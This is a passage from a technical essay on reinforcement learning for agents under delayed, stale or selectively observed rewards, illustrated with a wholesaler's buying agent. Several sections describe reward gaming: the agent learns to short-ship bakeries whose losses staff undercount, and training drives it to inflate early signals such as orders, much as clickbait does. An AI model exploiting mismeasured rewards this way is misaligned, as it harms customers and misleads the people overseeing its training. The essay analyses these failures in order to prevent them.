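Real ratios vary in both directions, but their product still becomes unstable. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, assume that the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². After t steps the variance of the product is

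e^(tσ²) − 1

If σ = 0.05, a typical ratio is within about 5% of one, and the variance is 0.28 after 100 steps, 11 after 1,000 and about 72 billion after 10,000. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted trajectories of 1,000 steps would give an estimate about as precise as 82 unweighted ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the curse of horizon. The problem is severe for language models because every token is a step, and the software agents in Zhang's survey averaged 131,000 tokens per trajectory.

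Trainers therefore accept some error in exchange for stability, a tradeoff that *EPIC* (2026) describes for methods that cut off large ratios. Cai and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ratios up to each token, which turns 131 back into 1.05. Hu and colleagues give each token only its own ratio, which corrects for what the agent would do in a situation but not for how often it would reach that situation. The maximum resulting error in the expected reward grows with the square of the total policy change over the trajectory, so at the same change per token, doubling the trajectory's length quadruples the maximum error. They therefore drop a whole trajectory if the agent's probabilities for its tokens have changed too much on average.

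The most common safeguard is clipping. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, give the formula

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where r is the importance ratio and A is how much better than average the attempt did. According to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), the standard limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If a short delivery did better than average, the update raises its probability until the ratio reaches 1.2 and then stops. If it did worse, the update stops lowering the probability at 0.8.

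Clipping limits how much one batch of old records can change the agent, but it doesn't make the records more representative. Yang and colleagues point out that it also checks only the token the agent chose, so the probabilities of all the other tokens can still shift. With very old data, the standard limits block much of what the agent could learn. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, widening the limits to 0 and 5 restored strong early learning. Training later collapsed because some updates penalised actions that had already become rare under the current policy.

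### How far behind the agent can be

Experiments on policy staleness measure lag in policy updates, not days. A lag of a few updates seems to do little harm. In *DORA* (2026), which allowed a lag of up to three updates, quality hardly changed. The agent was improving by only 0.113% per update, so using records three updates old could lower quality by at most about 0.34%.

In two studies, training at a lag of eight updates went well at first and then got worse. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics without special safeguards. Training at that lag was stable until about step 220 and then collapsed. It collapsed near step 150 at a lag of 16, and near step 130 at a lag of 32. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a run at a lag of eight at first did better than one at a lag of one, with a peak score near 0.34 compared with about 0.30. By step 449 its score had fallen to about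 0.14, so a trainer who had stopped early would have concluded that old data were harmless.

Safeguards can keep training stable when the data is old. Hu and colleagues dropped the trajectories on which the agent had changed most and stopped long failures from dominating the update. This kept a 30-billion-parameter model stable for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight. They also ran a smaller model for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four. Even when training is stable, however, old data is not as good as new data. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every method when the number of updates on each stored batch rose from 4 to 16.

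The size of the updates also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), the acting agent received new weights once every S updates. Whether training collapsed depended on S multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The runs that collapsed had a product of at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the same limit applied to a buyer with a lag of 60 updates, its learning rate would have to stay below about 5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a twentieth of the rate in FutureWorld. The limit may be quite different for other models. But a learning rate low enough to keep training stable would probably also make the buyer slow to learn that a competitor has opened.

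The wholesaler's trainer can reduce the lag by updating less often, with a larger batch of results each time. With a sixty-day delay, weekly updates would cut the lag from 60 updates to about nine, and monthly updates would cut it to two. The other common remedy, discarding finished attempts when too many are waiting for the trainer, is less useful here. Li and colleagues, in their work on mathematics, separate the lag that builds up while an agent generates an attempt from the lag that builds up while the finished attempt waits, and they use discarding to shorten the second. Most of the buyer's lag is also waiting time, but it comes from waiting to see whether restaurants stay or leave, and discarding records wouldn't make that happen sooner.

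### Why the correction misses a changed world

Importance ratios correct for changes in the agent but not in the world, because the environment's probabilities cancel out of them. The correction can even make the buyer's training worse. If today's policy is twice as likely to short-ship as April's was, the ratio doubles the weight of April's gain from short deliveries, even though that gain is outdated.

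Freezing the agent in April would only hide the problem, since every ratio would be exactly one and the records would look fresh. The experiments on lag can't settle how much this matters, because most of them used mathematics problems, whose answers don't change over time. A lag of eight updates may be safe if each update takes ten minutes but very harmful if each takes a week. A trainer should therefore record each trajectory's age in both updates and days, and set a separate limit for each.

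### Dividing one reward among many steps

When the result arrives, the trainer still has to work out which steps deserve credit for it. Group comparison credits every step in an attempt equally and relies on repetition, since useful steps should appear more often in the better attempts. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Outcomes to Actions* why this works less well in long tasks. The group's average reward estimates the chance of success at the start, but that chance changes along the way. After a successful search, an agent is much more likely to reach the right answer, so its later steps look good compared with the starting average even if they were pointless. In an experiment with search agents, this mismatch grew with the number of turns.

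When the trainer gets only one attempt at each situation, as in a real business, Hu and colleagues' method compares that attempt with the average for a batch of different tasks. In a controlled test on mathematics, the method scored within half a point of a group-based one. The wholesaler's trainer could likewise compare each delivery with the average for all deliveries in the batch.

Drift can distort that comparison. Suppose 3% of restaurants leave after deliveries in April, and a recession raises that to 6% after deliveries in June. If the agent switched to a new lettuce supplier in May, the lettuce will seem to have driven customers away. The trainer can avoid this mistake by comparing each delivery only with others from the same week, when economic conditions were the same. That doesn't help if the change affects only some customers, such as those near a new competitor.

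A learned critic offers finer credit. It is a second model, or an extra output of the first, that predicts the final result from the record so far. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested ordinary critics by trying several actions from the same point and playing each one out several times. Far from the end of the task, the critics ranked the actions little better than chance. The team added a prediction of the probability p that the task would eventually succeed, and based each action's credit on the change it caused:

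δₜ = pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

This credit counts for less when the predictions are poor. On five benchmarks, the method outperformed the other training methods in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points.

An outdated critic can assign blame to the wrong step. Suppose the critic learned in April that a restaurant stays with probability 0.95 even after incomplete deliveries. In May the agent sends a restaurant three incomplete deliveries, and the prediction stays at 0.95, so none of the three actions loses any credit. The fourth delivery is complete, but the restaurant has already decided to leave. The prediction falls from 0.95 to zero, and the complete delivery gets all the blame. Liu and colleagues' full method passes part of each change back to earlier steps, but the share shrinks with distance, so the complete delivery still gets the most blame. The weight on the critic would eventually fall as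 its predictions failed, but the trainer can measure those failures only after the outcomes arrive.

Other methods assign credit in hindsight. In *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026), the trainer waits for the outcome, adds it to the record of each earlier step, and has the model recalculate the probability of the action it took. Actions that become more probable once the model has the outcome get more weight. The trainer multiplies the reward by this weight and compares actions that the model took in the same situation on different attempts. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way succeeded on 96.35% of simulated household tasks and 79.43% of tasks in a simulated web shop. Both figures are more than five percentage points above the published results of an earlier method that compares actions without hindsight.

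The simulated house and shop don't change, so these results don't show how well the method works under drift. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the weights as "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". For example, if a recession closes a restaurant, the record ends with a lost customer, and a model given that information may well assign a higher probability to the earlier short deliveries. It would then give them extra weight although they had nothing to do with the closure. The method also can't use hindsight to locate mistakes when failure earns a reward of zero, because zero multiplied by any weight is zero. The wholesaler's trainer would have to give lost customers a negative reward.

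Jiang and colleagues also use hindsight, but they group actions by meaning, so that two differently worded searches for the same fact count as one. They compare what the agent does now with what it did in successful attempts. One version uses a fixed collection of successes from the original agent, which gives steadier results when new successes are rare. In the wholesaler's market, a collection from April would contain many profitable short deliveries, and training would keep steering the buyer back towards them after the competitor had opened.

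## Correcting for outcomes that are missing or seen selectively

Even when a trainer matches results to actions carefully, some results never arrive, and those that do are not a representative sample. The wholesaler's records leave out what other orders would have earned, and often why a customer left. The trainer sees outcomes selectively when the decision, the case or the delay affects which actions have a visible outcome. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because the new results are selected in the same way.

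### How 10,000 frauds become 2,300

Dhama, who works at Mastercard, gives an example of a payment network that handles a million payments a month, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Most of these frauds never reach the training data with a correct label:

| Stage | Frauds lost | Frauds left | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 4,000 | 6,000 | The bank declined the payment, so nobody learns what it was |
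| Reporting | 2,000 | 4,000 | The cardholder didn't notice, or the bank absorbed the loss |
| Maturity | 1,500 | 2,500 | The report is still on its way when training starts |
| Labelling | about 200 | about 2,300 | Somebody recorded the fraud as, say, a merchant's error |

The fraud rate in the training data is then about 0.24%, while the true rate is 1%. A longer outcome window would recover at most the 1,500 late reports.

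Obvious frauds at diligent banks are more likely to be reported than small ones at slow banks, so the trainer can't simply multiply the count by about four. Suppose two banks have the same rate of fraud, but one reports 90% of it and the other 30%. A model trained on the reports would treat the second bank's customers as a third as risky as the first's.

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, as when a cardholder forgets a purchase and disputes it. Even a low rate of such errors matters, because legitimate payments are so numerous. If a share a of legitimate payments carry a fraud label and a share b of frauds carry a legitimate one, then:

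true rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the observed fraud rate is 0.5%, a = 0.1% and b = 8%, the true rate is about 0.44%. False fraud labels outnumber missed frauds even though a is one-eightieth of b.

The wholesaler loses outcomes at similar points. If the buyer never sends a hospital a short delivery, nobody learns how hospitals react. One café leaves without giving a reason, and another hasn't left yet. A third leaves because of missing tomatoes, but staff blame prices.

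### Weighting the outcomes that arrive

The standard correction for selective outcomes is inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that the trainer gets to see a case's outcome, and each outcome that arrives counts for one divided by that probability. Suppose the buyer makes 100 short deliveries to cafés and 100 to hotels. The trainer learns what followed 80 of the café deliveries, after which 8 customers left, and 20 of the hotel deliveries, after which 8 also left. The estimated share of customers who leave is:

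- unweighted: (8 + 8) / (80 + 20) = 16%
- weighted: (8/0.8 + 8/0.2) / 200 = 25%

The weighted figure is right if the known hotels are typical of all hotels. If hotels about to leave also stop answering questions, the 20 known outcomes come mostly from satisfied hotels, and counting each one five times still underrepresents the dissatisfied ones. Weighting therefore requires that, among cases that look the same in the records, the chance of seeing an outcome doesn't depend on what the outcome is.

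It also requires every kind of case to have some chance of being seen. If hospitals never got a short delivery, weighting can't show how they would have reacted to one. A propensity just above zero is nearly as bad, since at 0.01 a single departure counts as a hundred.

Dhama multiplies the propensities for authorisation, reporting and maturity, which for the average fraud in the example gives 0.6 × 0.667 × 0.625 = 0.25. To make the correction less fragile, he combines the weights with a model that predicts the outcome. In its simplest form, before any correction for wrong labels, the estimate for a case is

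f + (O/q)(y − f)

where f is the predicted probability of the outcome, q is the propensity, y is the outcome, and O is 1 if the outcome arrived and 0 if it did not. Suppose the trainer predicted that 30% of the hotels would leave. Among the 20 known hotels that means 6 departures, but there were 8. Counted five times each, the two extra departures become ten among the 100 hotels, which raises the estimate to 40%. If the prediction had been 40% from the start, there would have been nothing to add, and a wrong propensity would have done no harm.

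Dhama proves that with enough data the method gives the right answer if, at each stage, either the propensity or the prediction is correct. For banks with few payments, he pulls the estimated propensities towards the network average. This adds a little bias but avoids enormous weights. Neither the method nor this adjustment helps if selection depends on something nobody recorded.

### Outcomes that are still on their way

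Late outcomes are easier to correct for than unreported ones, because they eventually arrive and their delays can then be measured. Much of the work on correcting for delays comes from advertising, starting with Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). Advertisers want to predict how many people will buy after seeing an ad, but a purchase can come up to a month later.

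Chapelle estimates two things together: the probability p that a case ever leads to a purchase, and the distribution of the delay, which is exponential with rate λ. Both can vary with the features of the case. A purchase after d days has the likelihood pλe^(−λd). A case that has been silent for s days has the likelihood

(1 − p) + pe^(−λs)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers those who will but haven't yet. *Display advertising* (2017) describes this as a mixture model fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed purchases and non-purchases most probable.

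Unlike a maturity curve, which corrects a total, this model gives a probability for each case. Suppose 10% of restaurants leave after a short delivery, with an average delay of four weeks. A restaurant that has stayed for two weeks still has a 6.3% chance of leaving because of that delivery, and after twelve weeks the chance is about 0.6%. The trainer can use these probabilities to include the losses still expected from each recent delivery when scoring it.

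Like the maturity-curve correction, this one fails if the delays change. Suppose the new competitor makes restaurants leave sooner, after an average of two weeks, while the share that eventually leaves stays at 10%. Two weeks after a batch of short deliveries, 6.3% of the restaurants have left. Under the old delays, only 39% of departures would have happened by then, so the trainer concludes that 16% will leave. The trainer can't tell from early results alone whether more restaurants will leave or the same share is leaving sooner. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard distribution and can change over time.

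*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes another approach, which is to record each case as a failure at once and add a second copy marked as a success if a purchase arrives. If the true purchase rate is p, the share of records marked as successes is b = p/(1 + p), and the trainer recovers the true rate as b/(1 − b). For example, if 10% of people buy, 9.1% of the records are successes. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) compares corrections of this kind with Chapelle's.

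This keeps the data fresh, but the successes that arrive today belong to cases from weeks ago. After a sudden change, the data therefore mix failures from the new market with successes from the old one. The method is also riskier for an agent than for a model that only predicts, because a provisional penalty makes the agent less likely to repeat the action. By the time the reward arrives, the agent has changed, so the reward may not undo the penalty's effect.

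### When investigators choose what to check

A trainer can get some outcomes sooner by paying people to investigate, but they don't check cases at random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied this with more than 75 million online card payments by European cardholders. Every day the fraud model ranks the payments by risk, and investigators phone the holders of the 100 riskiest cards. They label all the recent payments on those cards, so the trainer gets these labels the same day. The experiment assumed that labels for all other payments arrive after a week, with undisputed payments counted as legitimate.

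The investigators' labels are recent but cover only suspicious cards. The delayed labels cover everything but are a week old, and they are so numerous that they swamp the investigators' labels when the trainer pools the two. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model F on 15 days of investigators' labels and another, D, on eight days of delayed labels. They averaged the two predictions:

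P(fraud | x) = αP_F(fraud | x) + (1 − α)P_D(fraud | x)

They set α to 0.5. When they picked the best value for each day in hindsight, it averaged 0.52 and improved the results very little. The averaged model found about half as many fraudulent cards again as the pooled one:

| Training data | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013 | The same, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 21 | 25 |
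| Both kinds pooled | 22 | 25 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 32 |
| Two models averaged | 35 | 37 |
| All labels from the past week, without delay | 25 | 30 |

The ideal model in the last row was trained on the correct label for every payment in the previous week, which no bank could have. It still found fewer fraudulent cards than the averaged model. Its training data was mostly ordinary payments, while the investigators' labels came from cases like the ones it had to rank. However, it was better than the averaged model at ranking all payments from safest to riskiest, and the model trained only on investigators' labels was the worst at this.

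The averaged model's performance also fell less when the data changed suddenly. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues created ten sudden shifts by joining non-consecutive months of data. The share of fraudulent cards among those checked fell by 7.7% for the averaged model and by 12.5% for the model trained only on delayed labels.

They then tried to correct the investigators' sample with importance weighting, here the same inverse-propensity weights, but this made the results worse. Model F found 32 fraudulent cards per 100 in both periods without weights, but only 25 in 2013 and 26 in 2014–15 with them. The payments most likely to be fraudulent are also the most likely to be checked, so they got the smallest weights, although they matter most when choosing which 100 cards to check. The weighted model also used a different type of random forest, which may explain part of the drop. Weighting helped when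 the team drew a random sample from payments above €500, where selection depended only on the amount.

A trainer should therefore decide what the labels are for before correcting them. If the wholesaler's staff phone only restaurants that seem likely to leave, their notes are a good guide to whom to phone next, but they greatly overstate the harm a short delivery does. An agent's reward has to reflect that harm, so a method that improves the ranking of the riskiest cases may still produce a poor reward.

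### Applicants the lender refused

Lenders have a harder version of the problem, because a refused applicant never produces an outcome. Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers can rarely check these estimates, but Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (*Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024) had data on 1,967 small loans in Spain that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way.

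Only four of nine methods ranked better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. Labelling every refused applicant as bad did worst. Reweighting helped slightly, but it can only give more weight to accepted applicants, so it can't account for the kinds of applicant that appear only among the refused.

The researchers' own method ranked best. It discards refused applicants who are either so different from the accepted ones that any guess about them would be unreliable, or so similar that they add little information. A simple model then labels some of the remaining applicants, those it is confident about, and a stronger model trains on the enlarged data. The bad rate among the applicants that the lender would then accept fell from 23.9% to 22.1%. In a simulation where the researchers knew every outcome, the method recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by the missing data.

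Missing outcomes distorted the testing of models even more than their training. In the simulation, a test on accepted applicants predicted that about 1% of new loans would default, but 21% did. Kozodoi and colleagues roughly halved this error by including the refused applicants in the test. They drew a random outcome for each one, using the default probability from an existing scorecard, and averaged the test results over many draws. They estimated that better training raised the return on each dollar lent by as much as 2.07 percentage points, and better testing by as much as 5.67.

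A lender who learns only from accepted applicants can also keep making the same mistake indefinitely. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, study a lender who gains one unit from a repaid loan, loses one from a default and gets nothing from a refusal. Defaults correct the error when the lender wrongly accepts a group of applicants, but the lender never gets data that would correct a wrong refusal.

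Suppose 60% of a group would repay, so that each loan earns 0.2 units on average. The lender makes five loans and stops lending to the group if fewer than three are repaid. This happens 32% of the time, and the lender then forgoes an average of 0.2 units on every later applicant from that group.

Pacchiano and colleagues counter this with deliberate optimism. When the model would refuse an applicant, they sometimes add that applicant to the training data with a made-up "repaid" label, retrain, and approve the loan if the new model predicts repayment. The made-up label has a large effect when the lender has seen few similar applicants, and almost none once many similar applicants have defaulted. In tests on three standard datasets, none of them about loans, the method was three to five times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one.

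The analysis assumes that results arrive immediately and that the same kind of applicant always has the same chance of repaying. If that chance drifts, a lender that made a correct decision can keep following it after it has become wrong. A group that the lender rightly refused during a recession may be worth lending to a year later, but the lender has no new loans that would show it. Likewise, if the buyer stops ordering from a supplier after a bad batch of peppers, the buyer's records won't show any improvement when the supplier switches to a better farm.

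### What random approvals buy

The most reliable remedy is to approve a few cases at random. Monedo's 1,967 random loans included about 530 more bad ones than the same number of ordinary loans would have. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 with 17.33% interest in their profit calculation. With those figures, if the lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes, the extra defaults cost about $117,000.

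For that price, the lender can estimate the bad rate among all applicants with a standard error of about one percentage point. A hundred random loans would have cost a twentieth as much, but the standard error would have been nearly five points. The lender also knows the propensities exactly. If it approves a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each of those outcomes gets a weight of 50, and no unrecorded factor can have influenced which applicants it chose. However, the lender has to keep renewing the sample, because random loans made before a recession are weak evidence about applicants during it.

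People may resist random checks even when the checks are inexpensive. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that fraud investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, since each one takes time away from a suspicious case. Some actions are also too harmful to try at random. The wholesaler can order extra tomatoes on a few random days and throw some away, but it shouldn't leave a hospital short of food to measure the reaction. The trainer can forbid that action without estimating how much harm it would do.

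Language model agents already choose partly at random, so a trainer who stored the probability of each action knows some propensities without extra work. But as training concentrates the agent's choices on fewer actions, the probabilities of the others approach zero, and the weights on their rare outcomes become very large. The trainer can prevent this by having the agent make a small, fixed share of its decisions at random.

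### Missing results in agent training

Training on public events removes some of these problems because the event happens regardless of what the agent predicts. But over five days of FutureWorld, Han and colleagues found no usable answer for an average of 35.65% of questions when they checked the next evening. Some websites published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. They acknowledge that dropping these questions wastes computation and useful feedback, since many answers could still turn up later.

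Dropping unresolved questions may also bias the agent. Of 500 questions, about 178 would disappear. Suppose 40% of the remaining 322 resolve yes, but only 20% of the missing ones would have resolved yes, because a postponed event usually hasn't happened by the deadline. The true rate is then 33%, but an agent trained on the 322 learns to forecast 40%. Testing it only on resolved questions would not reveal the error. Checking again on later days would recover the late answers, and the team already waits an extra day for its separate daily benchmark. Postponed events need a rule, fixed in advance, for whether they count as a "no".

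Speed can also determine which results reach the trainer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small language model to write programs for data science competitions. Some programs ran in under a second and others took far longer, and the trainer updated the model as results came in. In one text-classification competition, the model settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

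They explain this with a formula. If the agent chooses program x with probability π(x) and it takes Δt(x) to run, then in a period T the trainer receives about

n(x) = π(x)T / Δt(x)

results from it. With two equally likely programs that take one minute and ten minutes, an hour yields 30 results from the fast one and three from the slow one. Multiplying each update by the program's running time cancels the difference. With this correction the agent found slower programs that scored higher, but its average running time still tended to fall.

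The formula holds if the agent divides its time between the programs in proportion to π. If each machine picks a new program whenever it finishes the last one, fast and slow results eventually arrive in proportion to π, so weighting by time would favour slow programs. In that case, the bias comes from slow programs that hit a time limit or are still running when the trainer updates the model. Yang and colleagues also mention time limits as a cause. Weighting cannot recover results that never arrive.

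A business agent may get results from some customers months before others. Cafés, for example, may order daily while hotels sign yearly contracts. A trainer who uses each result as it arrives will adapt the agent to cafés long before any hotel has responded. It is safer to hold back all the results of a given week's decisions until the slowest group has had time to respond, though the rewards will then be older. Waiting also prevents another bias in lending, where a default can show up after six months but full repayment takes two years. The first loans to finish in any batch are therefore mostly defaults, along with some that borrowers repaid early.

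The buyer can also cause missing data by ordering too little, because sales can't exceed the stock. Suppose customers want 8, 10 or 12 crates of tomatoes a day with equal probability, and the buyer stocks 10. It sells 8, 10 or 10, an average of 9.3. If it estimates demand from average sales and keeps ordering that amount, average sales fall to 8.9, then to 8.6, and eventually to 8, the lowest daily demand. If demand then doubles, recorded sales will stay at 8 a day.

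The simplest fix is to record what customers asked for as well as what they got. Where that isn't possible, the trainer can treat sales on a sold-out day as the minimum demand, much as Chapelle treats a missing purchase as one that may still come. But if the buyer sells out every day, the trainer still can't tell how much more could have been sold until the buyer places a larger order.

### What an agent learns if nobody corrects the data

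Uncorrected data can make a system look better as it gets worse. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) simulated a bank that starts with a representative set of borrowers and repeatedly retrains its model on the loans it approves. Using three sets of real loans and two types of model, they compared this bank with an ideal one that also learned whether refused applicants would have repaid.

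The ordinary bank's accuracy declined in almost every case. Its precision, the share of approved borrowers who repaid, held steady or rose slightly. Its measured recall, the share of good borrowers it approved, rose markedly, but this was misleading because the good borrowers it refused were missing from the data used to calculate it. Somebody watching these figures would conclude that the model was improving and might blame the falling accuracy on the market.

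An agent can do more damage than a scorecard, because training steers it towards whatever earns the most recorded reward. The short deliveries, for example, save $300 each but cost an average of $500 in lost business. Suppose bakeries leave as often as other customers but rarely explain why, so staff connect only half of their departures to a short delivery. The recorded cost for bakeries is then $250, and short-shipping them appears to earn $50 each time. The same error arises for any group in which staff trace less than 60% of the losses. The buyer can find such a group just by trying short deliveries on different customers, without knowing anything about the wholesaler's record-keeping. Training will then make it send more of them to the bakeries, however long the trainer waits for results.

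## Using early signals in place of the final outcome

Before a restaurant leaves a wholesaler, it often orders less or complains, and the wholesaler can see both within days. The trainer can reward the agent on these signals instead of waiting to see which restaurants leave. This helps most in a market that changes too fast for any outcome window to work, but it trains the agent to produce good signals, which may not lead to good outcomes.

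### Predicting the outcome from early signals

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. The old set contains early signals and final outcomes, but it doesn't have to record who took which action. The new set contains actions and early signals, but its outcomes haven't arrived. The trainer fits a model to the old data that predicts the outcome Y from the signals S and from X, whatever was known before the action:

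μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is called the surrogate index. The trainer calculates it for every recent action, and the average difference in the index between two actions is an estimate of the difference in their final outcomes.

In a linear model, this means multiplying the effect on each signal by that signal's weight. Suppose that in the wholesaler's old records, each crate missing from a restaurant's next order was associated with $60 less profit over the following year, and each complaint with $200 less. If the trainer finds after a week that short deliveries now cut the next order by three crates on average and lead to a complaint one time in ten, their predicted cost is $180 + $20 = $200. They save $300, so they still seem worthwhile.

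Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California, using nine years of records from four sites. They hid the later outcomes at one site, Riverside, and at the other three they hid who had been offered the programme. Using six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records from Riverside, they came close to the programme's true nine-year effect. The standard errors for employment were 35% smaller than with the full nine years of data, because the index leaves out variation that the early signals don't predict. But the four sites ran the same programme in the same state, so this was an easy test of whether an index stays accurate when conditions change.

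They were also estimating an average effect over many people, whereas an agent's trainer would use the index as the reward for each action. Errors unrelated to the action cancel out over many updates, but training reinforces any error that favours a particular action.

### What has to be true

The method requires that actions were assigned at random, or that X includes everything the choice of action depended on. It also requires two less familiar assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes in compact notation. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", A is the action, and G indicates whether a case belongs to the old data or the new.

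- Surrogacy: A ⊥ Y | S, X. The early signals carry the whole effect of the action, so for a trainer who has the signals, knowing the action as well wouldn't improve the prediction.
- Comparability: G ⊥ Y | S, X. The same signals lead to the same outcomes now as they did in the old data.

If both hold, the chance of an outcome splits into two parts:

P(y | x, a) = Σₛ P(s | x, a) · P(y | s, x)

The trainer can measure the link from action to signal, P(s | x, a), this week, but must still estimate the link from signal to outcome, P(y | s, x), from results that are months old. An index therefore removes only part of the reward staleness, and drift in the second link breaks comparability.

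Suppose that in April one restaurant in ten cuts its next order after a short delivery, and one in five of those leaves, which gives the 2% departure rate of the earlier example. Then the competitor opens and the rate rises to 10%. If this happens because half of the restaurants now cut their orders, and one in five of those still leaves, the index reaches 10% within a week. If instead one in ten still cuts its order but all of those leave, the index stays at 2%, and the trainer keeps rewarding short deliveries until the departures show up.

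Training an agent to raise early signals breaks surrogacy. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements. Clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the index overestimates how many purchases it will lead to. Adding a signal such as time spent on the website reduces the bias. The extra signal probably helps less with an agent, because training rewards any action that raises all the signals, whether or not anybody buys.

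A trainer can't detect either failure from early signals alone. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions can't be tested until somebody observes actions, signals and outcomes for the same cases.

The index can also be wrong even when the whole effect passes through the signals. A growing restaurant will order more next week and is also more likely to stay. If the old records don't include that growth, estimates from them of how much a larger order helps keep a customer will be too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that unrecorded causes like this lead to overestimates of long-term effects.

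### When the signal rises and the outcome falls

In the surrogate paradox, an action improves an early signal that predicts success, and yet makes success less likely. Suppose the buyer can offer restaurants a discount for ordering more next week. The trainer has fitted an index to old records, from before any such offers, that predicts whether a restaurant will still be a customer in six months:

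| | No offer | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants that raise their next order | 40% | 80% |
| Of those, share that stay | 90% | 75% |
| Of the others, share that stay | 70% | 55% |
| All restaurants that stay | 78% | 71% |
| Share predicted by the index | 78% | 86% |

The discount persuades restaurants to buy more than they can use, and some resent throwing away the excess. The index predicts that the offer will raise the share of restaurants that stay by eight percentage points, but the offer lowers it by seven. In both columns, restaurants that raised their orders are 20 points more likely to stay than the others, so a trainer who checked only whether the signal still predicted the outcome would find nothing wrong.

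Reversals like this seem to be rare in ordinary product experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them didn't consider reversals a common problem, and Microsoft had looked for an experiment with significant effects in opposite directions and found none. The exceptions were mainly in pricing, in games that get more money out of players, and in changes to the quality of content. For example, Facebook switched off several quality controls, including its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

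This evidence is less reassuring for training an agent than for a product team. Product teams usually propose a change because they think it will help. Training reinforces whichever of many variations raise the early signal, just as a publisher that selects headlines by clicks ends up with clickbait. The record of long experiments is also selective, because companies tend to stop experiments whose early results are very bad.

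### Evidence from Netflix and Meta

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the largest published check of a surrogate index. It used Netflix experiments that compared versions of the company's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups. The researchers predicted each member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measure. The index led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time. If Netflix had used the index to decide which changes to launch, 79% of the launched changes would have been ones that showed a significant gain after 63 days. Netflix would have launched 65% of all the changes that showed such a gain, and none that proved significantly harmful.

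Agreement with the 63-day results was fairly easy to achieve, because about four-fifths of them showed no significant effect. The early signal also overlapped with the outcome, since the first 14 days make up 22% of a 63-day average. There is much less overlap between a restaurant's order next week and whether it stays for a year.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is closer to training, because it used an index to learn a policy for choosing which customers to target. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the real effect. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months didn't detectably improve on existing practice. The policy trained on the index performed similarly to one trained on the true outcome, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power.

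Unlike these tests, Meta's system for predicting which customers won't pay was designed for a changing world. In *Mind the Gap*, Sarig, Guy and colleagues (2025) create provisional labels from signals that appear after each transaction, because the true labels arrive weeks or months late. This reduces the bias from drift but adds noise, because some of the provisional labels are wrong. On live traffic, the method produced a statistically significant increase in revenue after accounting for unpaid bills.

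Early signals are noisier than settled results but more current. Whether they give better estimates depends partly on the volume of data, so they tend to suit a payments company better than a wholesaler, which has fewer transactions. Suppose 10% of restaurants that receive incomplete orders will now leave their supplier, compared with 8% in the latest settled results. An early warning sign appears in 70% of those that will leave and 5% of those that won't, and the trainer corrects for both error rates. With 400 deliveries, estimates from either source are typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. With 4,000, the typical error is 0.8 points for the warning sign and 2.0 for the settled results, because more data reduces noise but doesn't correct for the change since those results settled. With only 100, the settled results are better, with an error of 3.4 points against 4.9.

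The comparison with Meta also fails because the buyer can produce some of its own signals, as it does with the discount, whereas a nonpayment model's signals come from the customers whose behavior it predicts.

### When lenders worked to the recorded variables

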